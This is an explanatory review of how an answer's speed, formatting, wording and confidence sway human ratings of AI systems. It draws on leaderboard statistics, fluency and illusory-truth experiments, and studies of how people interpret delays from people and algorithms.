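# How Speed and Polish Affect Human Judgments of AI Competence

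## When do speed and polish count as confounds?

An AI system's competence at a given kind of question is how reliably it answers such questions correctly. Most people cannot observe that directly. They see individual answers, how long each took to arrive, and how well each reads. Psychologists have studied for decades how features like these sway judgments of people and written statements, and researchers now measure the same influences on judgments of AI. The results matter beyond the individual reader because companies use people's judgments to rank AI models and train new ones.

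Suppose someone asks two chatbots how to get a wine stain out of a cotton shirt. Both give the same four steps and the same warning about hot water. One answer appears in full within a fraction of a second, as a plain paragraph. The other starts after two seconds and unfolds over the next ten, with numbered steps and the warning in bold. The person votes for the second. Since both answers make the same claims, the vote must rest on something else. It may reflect a real convenience, because numbered steps are easier to follow, or an impression that the second system worked harder, or a suspicion that the first answer was a stock reply. Because the answers differ in both delivery and formatting, it is impossible to tell from the vote which difference decided it.

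*Polish* covers the surface properties of an answer that can change while its claims stay the same, such as smooth wording, formatting, length and confident tone. *Processing fluency* is how easy a reader feels it is to take in a piece of information. Polish often produces this ease, as do a clear typeface and having seen the statement before, but heavy formatting can make an answer tiring to read. *Latency* is the total time an answer takes, including the delay before the first word. The second chatbot took two seconds to start and ten more to finish. *Streaming* means showing an answer on screen as the model writes it instead of all at once. It gives the user something to read during those ten seconds, so two answers with equal latency can feel quite different to the person waiting. *Reliance* means acting on an AI's answer, whether or not it is correct. The person with the shirt could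 vote for the second answer without relying on it, for example by phoning a dry cleaner instead.

A *rater* is a person who scores or compares AI answers for evaluation or training, and a *preference label* is a record of which of two answers a rater chose. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) introduced a public website that collects these labels on a large scale. A visitor asks a question, gets answers from two anonymous models, votes, and only then learns which models wrote them. This *blind vote* hides the brand but not the speed or polish. The site's operators convert the wins and losses into one score per model and publish a leaderboard. Developers also use preference labels to fit a *reward model*, which predicts the answers people will prefer, and then train another model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dropping Just a Handful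 of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* that the same statistical tool, the Bradley–Terry model, is used for both ranking and training. Anything that sways the raters can therefore affect both the leaderboard and the behavior of the next model.

### Cue validity and cue reliance

Whether it is a mistake to be swayed by a surface feature depends on how well the feature predicts correctness. Psychologists have a standard framework, the lens model, for comparing how well a feature predicts correctness with how much it influences judgments. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, trace it to the perception psychologist Egon Brunswik and his colleague Fritz Heider. In this model, a judge infers something not directly visible, the criterion, from visible cues, much as one sees an object through a lens. Each cue has some relation to the criterion and some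 relation to the judgment. Brunswik called the strength of a cue's relation to the criterion ecological validity. For AI answers, *cue validity* is how well an observable feature predicts that an answer is correct, and *cue reliance* is how strongly the judge's rating follows that feature.

Kaufmann and colleagues take their example from Kenneth Hammond, who brought the framework to clinical judgment in 1955. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of their responses to a Rorschach inkblot test. Hammond compared the estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. The correlation between each psychologist's estimates and the test scores, known as achievement, had a median of 0.47. Hammond also knew how each feature related to the test scores and to each psychologist's estimates, so he could ask where the accuracy came from.

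Later researchers turned that question into an equation. Take one regression that predicts the criterion from the cues and another that predicts the judge's ratings from the same cues. If the errors of the two regressions are uncorrelated, then

achievement = G × Rₑ × Rₛ

where G, the matching index, is the correlation between the two regressions' predictions, Rₑ is how predictable the criterion is from the cues, and Rₛ is how consistently the judge applies their own weights. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected these quantities for 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers. Achievement averaged 0.55 and matching 0.81, so people on the whole weighted cues rather sensibly. Matching was worse in tasks with more than three cues, though, at 0.71 against 0.88 for the simpler ones. An AI answer offers a reader far more than three cues, so the lower figure is probably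 the better guide, even if none of these tasks involved a chatbot.

A judgment is distorted when the judge relies on a cue more than its validity warrants, or in the wrong direction. *Represented but misread* (2026) contains a clear case of each, although the judges were language models, not people. In one task, the models judged whether reviews were truthful. After post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, all of them treated length and detail as signs of truthfulness, although the correlation was only 0.03. They ignored first-person pronouns, the most valid single cue (a correlation of −0.33). In another task, the models distinguished AI-written chat messages from human ones. The human messages contained more long words, yet several post-trained models treated long words as a sign of AI authorship. Qwen3, one of these models, had a matching index of −0.61,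 which means that it weighted the cues largely in the wrong direction.

How much human raters rely on a cue is much easier to measure than whether that cue tracks competence. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers from 21 models on a scale of 1 to 100. Among answers to the same prompt, each extra standard deviation of length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, and each extra standard deviation of lists and headings with a rating 1.93 points higher. People also perceived longer answers as more factual, while the density of numbers and capitalized names, a rough proxy for specific information, had almost no relation to perceived factuality. This is good evidence about which cues raters rely on, but it doesn't establish that those cues distorted their judgments,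 because the analysis includes no independent check of which answers were correct, and longer answers may have contained more true information.

When a rater does follow a worthless cue, the loss of accuracy is easy to calculate. Suppose a rating based on the claims alone would correlate 0.6 with correctness. If the rater gives equal weight to polish, and polish varies from answer to answer with no relation to correctness, the correlation falls to 0.6 ÷ √2, or about 0.42, even though the rater has read the claims just as well as before.

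Cue validity also depends on what else the judge knows, because cues carry overlapping information. If systems that write carefully also tend to cite correctly, a reader who cannot check a legal citation might reasonably give some weight to polish. A reader who has looked the citation up learns little more about it from the prose, so giving polish the same weight can be a mistake.

### The same feature can be a confound or part of the product

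A *confound* is something that affects a judgment but isn't part of what the judgment should measure, so whether speed or polish is a confound depends on what the judgment is for. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), who also wrote the PRISM analysis, apply this point to delivery in *Worth the Wait?*. They argue that the way an answer reaches the screen is a confound when a leaderboard is meant to rank models by their writing alone, but should count when the leaderboard is meant to rate the whole experience of using a model. In their field study of a French government arena, the same stored text won far fewer votes when it appeared at once than when it streamed. That result is evidence of bias if the leaderboard is meant to rank only writing, and a finding about what users like if it is meant to rate the whole experience.

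Even when the goal is to evaluate the service, a vote isn't necessarily a good measure of it. A vote compares two answers, so if both are slow, the delay doesn't change which one wins, though the user still had to wait. Someone who wants to count speed as part of the product needs another measure alongside the vote, such as whether people ask another question.

Whether polish counts as a confound also depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. Before rating anything, PRISM participants scored how important various qualities of an AI's answers were to them, on a scale of 0 to 100. Being factual and informative averaged 88.7, and being well-written and coherent averaged 86.8. So people want good writing for its own sake, and a business choosing a chatbot to talk to its customers has good reason to count it. A hospital choosing a model to check drug interactions has much less reason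 to, except where clear layout prevents a misreading.

A confident tone is harder to defend as part of a service. An answer that sounds more certain than it should may be pleasant to read, but it leaves the user less able to judge whether to act on it. If the service includes helping people decide when to rely on an answer, unwarranted confidence makes the service worse but may raise its ratings.

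When raters judge competence, they can legitimately use speed and polish as evidence, though neither is part of competence itself. Either becomes a confound when a rater gives it more weight than its cue validity (how well it predicts competence) warrants.

### How polish becomes rating points

The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor *i* a score θᵢ and sets the probability that A beats B at

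P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)).

An equivalent form gives each competitor a positive strength s = e^θ, so that A wins with probability s_A / (s_A + s_B). *RobotArena ∞* (2025) uses this form to rank robot control systems from human comparisons. In both forms, the analyst chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Only differences between scores affect the result, so a leaderboard has to fix one model's score as an anchor.

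If two models, A and B, are equally accurate and equally polished, each should win half of their comparisons, which is odds of 1 to 1. If more polish then doubles A's odds to 2 to 1, A wins 2 / (2 + 1), or 67%, of the comparisons. On the usual leaderboard scale, 400 points correspond to tenfold odds, so doubled odds put A 400 × log₁₀ 2, or about 120 points, above B, even though the two are still equally accurate.

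The effect can also reverse a ranking. Suppose B is more accurate than A, by enough to win 60% of comparisons at equal polish, or odds of 1.5 to 1. A's polish still doubles A's odds, to 2 ÷ 1.5, or 1.33 to 1. A then wins 57% of comparisons and leads by about 50 points, despite being less accurate.

Collecting more votes doesn't solve this. Random errors, such as misclicks or a rater's passing mood, tend to cancel out as votes accumulate, but polish pushes votes in the same direction each time. More votes therefore shrink the margin of error without removing the bias. In the model, the score difference between A and B is the sum of a difference in accuracy and a difference in polish, and an analyst can estimate only the sum from votes alone. Separating the two requires either an experiment that varies only polish or measurements of the answers' surface features. LMArena, the company behind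 the Chatbot Arena leaderboards, adds such measurements to the Bradley–Terry model for its style-controlled rankings.

How much this matters depends on how close the competitors are. Huang and colleagues found that removing the most influential 0.003% of votes could change which model ranked first on Chatbot Arena. With a lead that fragile, even a slight preference for polish could decide first place. Giving each model a single score is also a simplification. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) notes that Chatbot Arena assumed this simplification without testing it. If polish attracts some voters and irritates others, or matters more on some questions, a single score will average over those differences.

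### Discrimination and readiness to accept

Users and reviewers often see only one answer and decide whether to accept it. *Discrimination* is a judge's ability to accept correct answers more often than wrong ones, which is different from a general readiness to accept answers. Anyone assessing a warning, a training course or a new interface has to distinguish the two, because a change in readiness can look like an improvement in skill.

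A reviewer might check 200 AI answers, half of them correct, and accept 80 of the correct ones and 40 of the wrong ones. The reviewer then reads an article about fluent mistakes by chatbots, grows warier of all answers, and on a similar batch accepts 60 correct answers and 20 wrong ones. The reviewer now accepts half as many wrong answers but rejects 40 correct ones instead of 20, so the total number of mistakes is still 60. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers is still 40 percentage points, and d′, the usual measure of discrimination in signal-detection theory, is still about 1.09. A reviewer who had become better at spotting errors might accept 80 correct answers and 20 wrong ones.

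Wariness may still be worthwhile in a safety review, where one missed dangerous flaw can do more harm than many needless second checks. But when most answers are correct, and wrongly accepting an answer is about as harmful as wrongly rejecting one, wariness does more harm than good. With 180 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, the same change in acceptance rates raises the expected number of mistakes from 44 to 76.

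Polish can affect readiness, discrimination or both. If all of a system's answers are equally polished, a reader who likes polish may simply accept more of them, both correct and wrong. If polish varies between answers without tracking correctness, the same reader will accept some polished wrong answers and reject some unpolished correct ones, which lowers discrimination. Which of these effects a study can detect depends on its measure. Achievement in the lens model is a correlation, so it stays the same if a rater adds ten points to every rating, and a study that relies on it would miss that increase. A study of average trust would detect the increase, but couldn't show whether people had become worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

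## Why do statements that are easy to read seem truer, and their authors more expert?

Long before chatbots existed, psychologists noticed that people put more trust in statements that are easy to take in. The usual explanation is that when something like dark print makes a statement easy to process, readers feel this ease, often without noticing where it comes from, and attribute it to whatever they are judging. They take it as a sign of truth when deciding whether the statement is true, and as a sign of ability when assessing its author.

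Many features can start this process. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists the contrast between print and background, the readability of handwriting and fonts, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent. None of these depends on whether the writer or speaker is right. How people interpret the ease seems to be partly learned. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people came to associate easy processing with falsehood, and easy statements then seemed less true to them. People presumably learn from everyday life to associate ease with truth, whether or not that association is sound.

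### Print, repetition and rhyme

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether statements seem truer when their color makes them easier to read. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a computer screen, half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which stood out against the white background, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to see. The students judged the clearer statements true more often than chance and the fainter ones true at chance level, even though the color of the letters has no bearing on where a city is. The difference was small, about 0.13 standard deviations.

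The difference may not be reliable either. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies modeled on a later color-contrast experiment. Participants read high-contrast statements faster than low-contrast ones, so the contrast did make processing easier, but it had no effect on which statements they judged true. After combining their data with the published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought. Their participants may not have felt the difference in ease, or they may have felt it and given it no weight, and reading times alone are not enough to tell which.

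There is much stronger evidence that repetition makes statements seem truer. In a typical experiment, participants read a list of trivia statements whose truth they are unlikely to know. Later they rate a mixture of old and new statements, and they tend to rate the old ones as truer. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. *The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) combined 51 studies that measured the effect in two ways. Truth ratings of the same statement rose by 0.39 standard deviations from one encounter to the next, and repeated statements were rated about 0.5 standard deviations truer than new ones in the same session.

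Ye and colleagues updated the estimate with 182 studies and 31,184 participants. Small studies with null results were scarcer than expected, which is a sign of publication bias. After correcting for this, Ye and colleagues put the effect at 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). They had to fill in missing statistics for many results, but the estimate stayed between 0.35 and 0.44 when they did so in other reasonable ways.

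Ease may not be the whole explanation. According to a rival account, referential theory, people judge a statement true when its parts fit together in memory, so hearing twice that Osorno is in Chile makes it seem truer by strengthening the link between the city and the country. Repeating a statement in different words made it seem truer by at least as much as repeating it exactly, which suggests that people don't need to recognize the wording. The two accounts are compatible, because a well-connected memory is also easier to process.

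*Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* (2026) analyzes truth judgments with a diffusion model, which treats each judgment as evidence building up until it reaches a threshold for answering "true" or "false". People read repeated statements faster and started out closer to the "true" threshold. Evidence for "true" also built up faster, but only when the model included reading time. Starting closer to "true" makes people more ready to accept a statement, whether it is true or false. In the data that Ye and colleagues collected, repetition raised ratings by 0.46 standard deviations for true statements and 0.33 for false ones. That difference is too small to be statistically reliable, so there is little sign that repetition helps people tell true statements from false ones.

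Rhyme can make a statement easy to process even when the reader hasn't seen it before. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh tested its effect on unfamiliar sayings, because American students already rate a familiar proverb as more accurate than a fresh paraphrase of it (McGlone and Tofighbakhsh, 1999). People may also assume that an old saying has survived for a good reason, as The American Scholar's *If It Talks Like the Truth* points out. The researchers collected 30 unfamiliar rhyming aphorisms and replaced the final word of each with a synonym, so that "Caution and measure will win you treasure" became "Caution and measure will win you riches". *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000) reports that participants judged the rhyming versions to be more accurate descriptions of human behavior. However, some of the altered sayings may have seemed clumsy as well as unrhymed, because synonyms are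 never perfect substitutes.

### Reading ease, vocabulary and confidence

Discussions of good writing often confuse ease of reading, elaborate vocabulary and expressed confidence. Suppose a doctor tells a patient, "A clot blocked an artery in your heart", and writes in the notes, "Thrombotic occlusion of a coronary artery". Most patients would find the note harder to read, but it might do more to convince them that its writer had medical training. A cardiologist would read both easily. Adding "probably" before "blocked" would make the first sentence express less confidence without making it harder to read.

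Jargon can therefore hurt an author's credibility by making the text harder to read, but it can also help by suggesting learning. When Oppenheimer polled 110 Stanford undergraduates for *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006), 86.4% admitted they had used complicated language to make an essay seem more valid or intelligent. This strategy has some basis, because earlier research cited by Oppenheimer found that students who used more long words in class assignments also had higher SAT scores and exam grades.

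Oppenheimer took excerpts from six personal statements from graduate school applications. He made a highly complex version of each by replacing every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in the Microsoft Word thesaurus, and a moderately complex version by replacing every third one. Each of 71 students read one excerpt, decided whether to admit the applicant, and said how confident they were. On a scale from −7 (confident rejection) to 7 (confident acceptance), the originals averaged 0.67, the moderately complex versions −0.17 and the highly complex versions −2.1.

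Using a thesaurus this mechanically can produce bad prose, so the readers may have been marking down misused words. To get around this problem, Oppenheimer had 39 students read a paragraph by Descartes in either a simple or a more complex published translation and rate the author's intelligence from 1 to 7. Students who knew the author was Descartes rated him 6.5 after reading the simple translation and 5.6 after the complex one. When students thought the author was anonymous, the ratings were 4.7 and 4.0. A clumsier translator could explain this result, so Oppenheimer also took the sociology dissertation abstract with the highest proportion of long words, out of 25, and used a thesaurus to replace those words with shorter ones. If mechanical substitution were the problem, the simplified abstract should have done worse. Instead, 85 students rated its author's intelligence at 4.80, against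 4.26 for the original.

The students also rated how hard each passage was to understand. In the experiment with personal statements, the correlation between complexity and admission ratings weakened from −0.24 to −0.14 once Oppenheimer controlled for difficulty, which is consistent with difficulty explaining much of the effect. The same analysis was inconclusive for the translations and the abstract. He therefore varied only reading ease, printing the same essay in either Times New Roman or an ornate italic font. Readers rated the author's intelligence at 4.50 in the plain font and 4.04 in the ornate one.

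These results come from well-educated students who judged needlessly complex writing and could work out what the long words meant. Oppenheimer accepts that specialists might react differently, since jargon is easy for them to read and its absence could mark the author as an outsider. A long word may also be worth using when it is more precise than a short one.

Confidence has been harder to isolate. In a 2013 experiment by Carpenter, Wilford, Kornell and Mullaney, students watched a short video in which an instructor explained a scientific concept. In one version, the instructor stood upright, made eye contact and spoke smoothly without notes. In the other, the instructor slumped, looked away and read haltingly. Students who saw the smooth version expected to remember more but did not learn significantly more. Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues repeated the comparison in *The effect of instructor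 fluency on students' perceptions of instructors*, using a 22-minute lecture that the same instructor gave either confidently or hesitantly. Students rated the instructor higher after the confident lecture, but their test scores did not consistently differ.

Later studies disagree about whether a smooth delivery helps students learn. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*, again found a gain only in confidence. Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues (2020), in *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance*, found that it can improve learning too. One reason may be that students pay closer attention to a speaker who seems engaged.

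The lecturers varied their voice, posture and engagement together, so these experiments cannot show how a written "probably" affects readers. Some of the studies that Ye and colleagues collected offer more relevant evidence. The effect of repetition on a statement's perceived truth was 0.57 standard deviations smaller when participants first encountered the statement with a qualifier such as "it is unlikely that", though this estimate rests on only seven results. Such a qualifier is also part of the claim, so it is reasonable for readers to doubt the statement.

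### When the effect weakens or reverses

Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, emphasize that a statement feels easy or hard to read compared with some standard, such as the other statements a person has just read. A page of crisp black text feels easier after a bad photocopy than after twenty similar pages. According to one version of this idea, the discrepancy-attribution hypothesis, surprise at this ease makes a statement seem true. Aktepe and Heck tested this by showing runs of low-contrast statements and then unexpectedly switching to high contrast, but the switch made no difference to judgments of truth.

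It is still unclear how much the effect of repetition depends on people being able to compare repeated statements with new ones. Some individual studies found a weaker effect when one group of participants judged only repeated statements and another judged only new ones. Ye and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.17 standard deviations in such designs, and at 0.38 when each participant saw both kinds. But the first estimate was based on only five results, and its confidence interval ran from −0.28 to 0.61.

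People can also discount ease or difficulty when its cause is obvious. Oppenheimer printed an admissions essay in faint, streaky text on a printer low on toner. Of 27 students, those who read the faint copy rated the author's intelligence at 5.0, compared with 4.0 for a normal copy, and were more inclined to admit the applicant. He suggests that the students saw why the essay was hard to read, tried to allow for it, and overcorrected. He had found something similar in earlier experiments with surnames. People usually judge a name that comes easily to mind to be common, but they tended to rate a famous person's surname as less common, apparently because they knew why it came to mind.

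The ornate font result does not fit this explanation easily. Oppenheimer had printed the instructions and rating scales in the same font so that students would not think the applicant had chosen it, and all five students he interviewed attributed it to the experimenter. The font still lowered students' opinion of the applicant. Perhaps they knew who had chosen it without realizing that it made the essay feel difficult. Oppenheimer suggests that a cause must be more obvious when people are short of time, and can be less obvious when they are motivated to think carefully. But without an independent measure of how obvious a cause is, the theory can explain a result in either direction.

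Warnings seem to help more when they tell people which distinction to make. The advantage of rhyming aphorisms shrank when McGlone and Tofighbakhsh cautioned participants to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning. In studies of repetition, general warnings that some statements might be false did much less. The effect of repetition was 0.34 standard deviations with a warning at first exposure and 0.44 without one, and Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference after accounting for other features of the studies.

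Asking participants to judge whether each statement was true when they first read it made a bigger difference. Repetition then raised perceived truth by only 0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.42 when the initial task was unrelated to truth. This may be because judging a statement brings relevant knowledge to mind, so people rely less on how easy the statement feels to read. The protection may fade after about two days. In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) found no effect of repetition when people focused on accuracy, whether they had seen a little advertising or a lot.

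### Does hard-to-read text make people think harder?

Alter, Oppenheimer, Epley and Eyre argued in 2007 that if easy reading makes people more likely to agree, difficult reading might make them more careful. They gave 40 Princeton students three math problems with tempting wrong answers. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Students who read the problems in a normal font solved 1.90 of the three on average, while those who read them in a hard-to-read font solved 2.45. They proposed that this was another case of misattribution, in which students mistook the difficulty of reading for difficulty in the problem, and so thought more carefully.

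The finding became famous through Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and other bestsellers. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) later pooled the original experiment with 16 replication attempts, with 7,367 participants in total. Participants averaged 1.43 correct answers with the normal font and 1.42 with the difficult one. The 95% confidence interval for the difficult font's effect ran from 0.06 fewer correct answers to 0.05 more. Only the original experiment had found a significant benefit from the difficult font.

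Meyer and colleagues also traced the original result to a single problem, about machines making widgets. At Princeton, 16 of 20 students solved it with the difficult font and only 4 of 20 with the normal one, while the two groups did almost equally well on the other problems. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved the widget problem. If half of the normal-font group had solved it too, the experiment's p-value would have been 0.36. The most likely explanation is that the normal-font group happened to contain unusually few people who could solve that problem.

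Alter, Oppenheimer and Epley replied that extra thought can help only people able to solve the problems. This is reasonable, but the data do not show the predicted benefit. Across four experiments with Yale students, those with the difficult font scored slightly lower. In two experiments, Meyer and colleagues told participants after their first attempt that the tempting answers were wrong, then let them try again. With this hint, 2,145 people could solve all three problems. On their first attempt, these people had averaged 2.46 correct answers with the normal font and 2.45 with the difficult one.

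Difficult fonts slowed people down slightly, from about 50 seconds to 53, perhaps only because the text took longer to read. In *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency*, a reply to Alter and colleagues, Thompson and colleagues (2013) distinguish how easily someone can read a problem from how easily an answer comes to mind. The bat-and-ball problem can be hard to read and still bring "10 cents" to mind at once. If people stop thinking because an answer came easily, a harder-to-read font won't make them think longer.

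Tests on other tasks have also given the theory little support. Four of five attempts to replicate an effect of font on reasoning about syllogisms failed. In 2015 Meyer and colleagues still thought that hard-to-read fonts might help memory, because several groups had reported such a benefit. In *Disfluent Difficulties Are Not Desirable Difficulties*, Taylor, Sanson and colleagues later tested Sans Forgetica, a font promoted as a memory aid, and found no such benefit.

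### How large and reliable are the effects?

In the table, a positive number means the easier version did better, and the unit is one standard deviation of people's ratings or scores.

| Easier and harder versions | Outcome | Difference | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated or new statement | Perceived truth | +0.37 | Ye and colleagues: 182 studies |
| Clear or faint color | Perceived truth | +0.13 | Reber and Schwarz: 229 students |
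| Shorter or longer words | Author's rated intelligence | +0.44 | Oppenheimer: 85 students |
| Plain or ornate font | Author's rated intelligence | +0.48 | Oppenheimer: 51 students |
| Normal or faint toner | Author's rated intelligence | −1.09 | Oppenheimer: 27 students |
| Plain or difficult font | Math problems solved | +0.01 | Meyer and colleagues: 7,367 people |

A difference of 0.37 means, roughly, that a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a new one about 60% of the time. For a difference of 0.13, the figure is about 54%.

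The larger effects reported for authors' intelligence are much less certain. Oppenheimer reports that long words affected admission ratings significantly at the 0.05 level, but his test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09. A simpler test in the same experiment, the correlation between complexity and ratings, gives a p-value just below 0.05. The two-sided p-values are about 0.06 for the translations, 0.05 for the simplified abstract and 0.10 for the ornate font. Four results in the same direction are more persuasive than any one of them, so readers probably do think somewhat less of authors who are needlessly hard to read, though how much less is unknown.

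The reversal with faint toner calls for even more caution. With only 27 students, a difference had to exceed about 0.8 standard deviations to be significant, so a significant result in an experiment this small is likely to exaggerate the true effect. The first study of hard-to-read math problems found a difference of 0.71 among 40 students, but the difference vanished in larger samples.

Repetition has by far the best evidence, but its effect varies a lot. Ye and colleagues estimate it at 0.41 standard deviations for plain statements, such as trivia, and 0.17 for news headlines. The effect is perhaps smaller for headlines because readers already have some idea of which ones are plausible, or because the format makes them wary.

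## What do people infer from how long a person or a machine takes to answer?

People can take a fast answer as a sign of confidence and a slow one as a sign of effort, so the same wait can count for or against whoever is answering. Researchers have found both inferences in judgments of people and machines, and it is hard to predict which one a given wait will produce. For example, if a customer asks a pharmacist whether two medicines are safe to take together and the pharmacist says yes at once, the customer may conclude that the pharmacist is sure or hasn't bothered to check. After half a minute's silence, the same yes may sound doubtful or careful.

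### Speed as a sign of confidence

People tend to answer faster when they are surer, so speed is a reasonable guide to their confidence. *Inferring subjective states through the observation of actions* (Patel, Fleming and Kilner, 2012) tested whether observers can use speed to judge another person's confidence. Participants saw two images in quick succession and decided which one contained a striped patch with higher contrast than the rest. They answered by moving a marble into one of two holes, then rated their confidence from 1 to 6. Later they watched 390 video clips of two other people's hands making the same kind of choice, and guessed how confident each person had been.

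The researchers started every clip 300 milliseconds before the hand moved, so observers couldn't see how long the person had hesitated and could judge only the movement. Even so, 12 of the 13 observers in the analysis gave significantly higher confidence ratings to faster movements, and their guesses tracked the confidence that the filmed people had reported. Observers also seemed to compare the movements with their own speed. With two exceptions, observers who moved more slowly than the filmed people rated those people as more confident than themselves, and observers who moved faster rated them as less confident.

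In *Comparing self- and hetero-metacognition in the absence of verbal communication*, Vuillaume, Martin and colleagues (2020) studied 48 people working in pairs. One person, the responder, pressed a key to say which of two tones was higher, while the other watched and guessed how confident the responder was. When the observer could hear the tones, response time accounted for 42% of the link between the responder's confidence and the observer's guess. When the observer wore a soundproof headset, it accounted for 49%, but this difference is too small to show that observers relied more on timing when they had less other information.

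In Vuillaume and colleagues' task, response time was a fair cue to how confident responders were but a poor cue to whether they were right, because confidence was itself a weak guide to correctness. The study also measured how well the observers' guesses separated correct answers from wrong ones, using a score that is roughly the chance that a correct answer gets a higher guess than a wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Observers who heard the tones scored 0.59, and those who didn't scored 0.53. The responders' ratings of their own confidence scored only 0.60 when they worked alone.

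People make similar inferences in conversation, where replies usually come within 200 to 300 milliseconds. *Investigating the Effects of Response Times in Human-AI Communication on User Perception* (Lavnikevich, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Matzinger and colleagues in which longer pauses made speakers seem less knowledgeable and less confident. When the speaker was non-native, listeners sometimes attributed the pause to the language instead, much as readers discount the difficulty of reading unclear print when they can see its cause.

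### Time as a sign of effort

People also judge the quality of something by how much work seems to have gone into it, a habit that Kruger, Wirtz, Van Boven and Altermatt named the effort heuristic in 2004. In one of their experiments, described in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020), the researchers told participants how long an artist had spent on each of two paintings, and swapped the times for half of the participants. People gave higher ratings to whichever painting had supposedly taken longer.

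In 2011, Buell and Norton reported a related effect, which they called the labor illusion. Using simulated travel and dating websites, they found that people could prefer a site that made them wait to one that returned identical results instantly, provided the slower site showed the work it was doing. They measured how much people valued the service, and attributed the effect partly to feelings of reciprocity toward a provider that had worked for them. A customer can feel that way without believing that the results are more accurate.

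However, people don't always value extra work. In experiments by Kupor, Tormala, Norton and Rucker in 2014, more thought improved people's opinion of difficult decisions but generally lowered their opinion of easy ones, though the effect for easy decisions was not always reliable. Similarly, few people would trust someone's answer to 7 plus 5 more because it took a minute instead of a second.

### Why slow algorithms seem less accurate

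Efendić and colleagues applied this idea to machines. They expected people to think prediction is hard for humans but easy for algorithms, so the same delay would suggest that a person was being careful but that something was wrong with an algorithm. They tested this in seven studies with 1,928 participants.

In the first study, 304 people imagined working in university admissions and having to predict how well six applicants would do. Some participants received predictions from a colleague, and the others received them from an algorithm called StatCast. Participants read that three predictions had arrived quickly (e.g. "immediately") and three slowly (e.g. "after a long pause"). The second study, with 302 people, used sales forecasts and showed participants the predicted numbers. In both studies, participants judged slow human predictions more accurate than fast ones, and slow algorithmic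 predictions less accurate. The effects were small. In standardized units, slowness raised accuracy ratings by 0.25 and 0.15 for the colleague and lowered them by 0.11 and 0.14 for the algorithm.

The third study repeated the sales task with 486 people. About 81% thought predicting sales was difficult for a person, and 79% thought it was easy for an algorithm. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the accuracy of the colleague's predictions 4.85 on average when they were slow and 3.34 when they were fast. The algorithm's predictions averaged 4.69 when slow and 4.91 when fast. Slowness raised the colleague's rating about seven times as much as it lowered the algorithm's. The difference for the colleague was much larger than in the earlier studies, perhaps because this version of the accuracy question mentioned the speed of the response.

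Participants also rated effort, and thought that both the colleague and the algorithm had worked harder when they were slow. For the colleague, greater perceived effort was associated with higher perceived accuracy and accounted for the whole benefit of being slow. For the algorithm, perceived effort was unrelated to perceived accuracy. This explains why the algorithm's extra perceived effort didn't improve its ratings, but not why people rated it lower when it was slow. Efendić and colleagues suggest that people may take slowness as a sign of a bug, but they did not test this.

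The penalty for slow predictions also appeared when participants had no fast ones to compare them with. In the fifth study, 236 people rated StatCast's predictions for 12 English football matches. The predictions were real forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight, and each participant read descriptions of only fast predictions or only slow ones. Perceived quality averaged 4.68 for fast predictions and 4.06 for slow ones. The gap widened from 0.44 on the first match to 0.78 on the last, even though participants got no feedback on whether any predictions were right.

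Response time also affected what people said they would do. In the sixth study, 200 participants were more inclined to disregard the StatCast algorithm and consult a colleague when it was slow (3.90 out of 7) than when it was fast (3.48). A separate group of 50 who knew nothing about its speed averaged 3.54, which suggests that slowness reduced trust in the algorithm rather than speed increasing it.

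In the last study, participants picked three football predictions that would each earn them five pence if correct. They saw how many seconds each prediction had taken, roughly 1 to 3 for fast ones and 11 to 13 for slow ones. Of the 600 picks, 381, or 63.5%, were fast predictions. That is too far from half to be chance, even allowing for each of the 200 people making three picks. Americans, who knew less about the league, chose fast predictions 67.6% of the time, compared with 59.3% for the British. This fits the idea that people rely more on speed when they can't judge the content, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

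These studies provide good evidence about what people think slowness means, but participants read about delays and never waited for an answer. A phrase such as "after an extensive delay" suggests more strongly that something has gone wrong than waiting the same number of seconds might. The pattern also did not hold in a supplementary study that described the source as having average expertise. Participants in that study judged slow predictions more accurate whether they came from a person or an algorithm.

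### People think machines are more confident than humans

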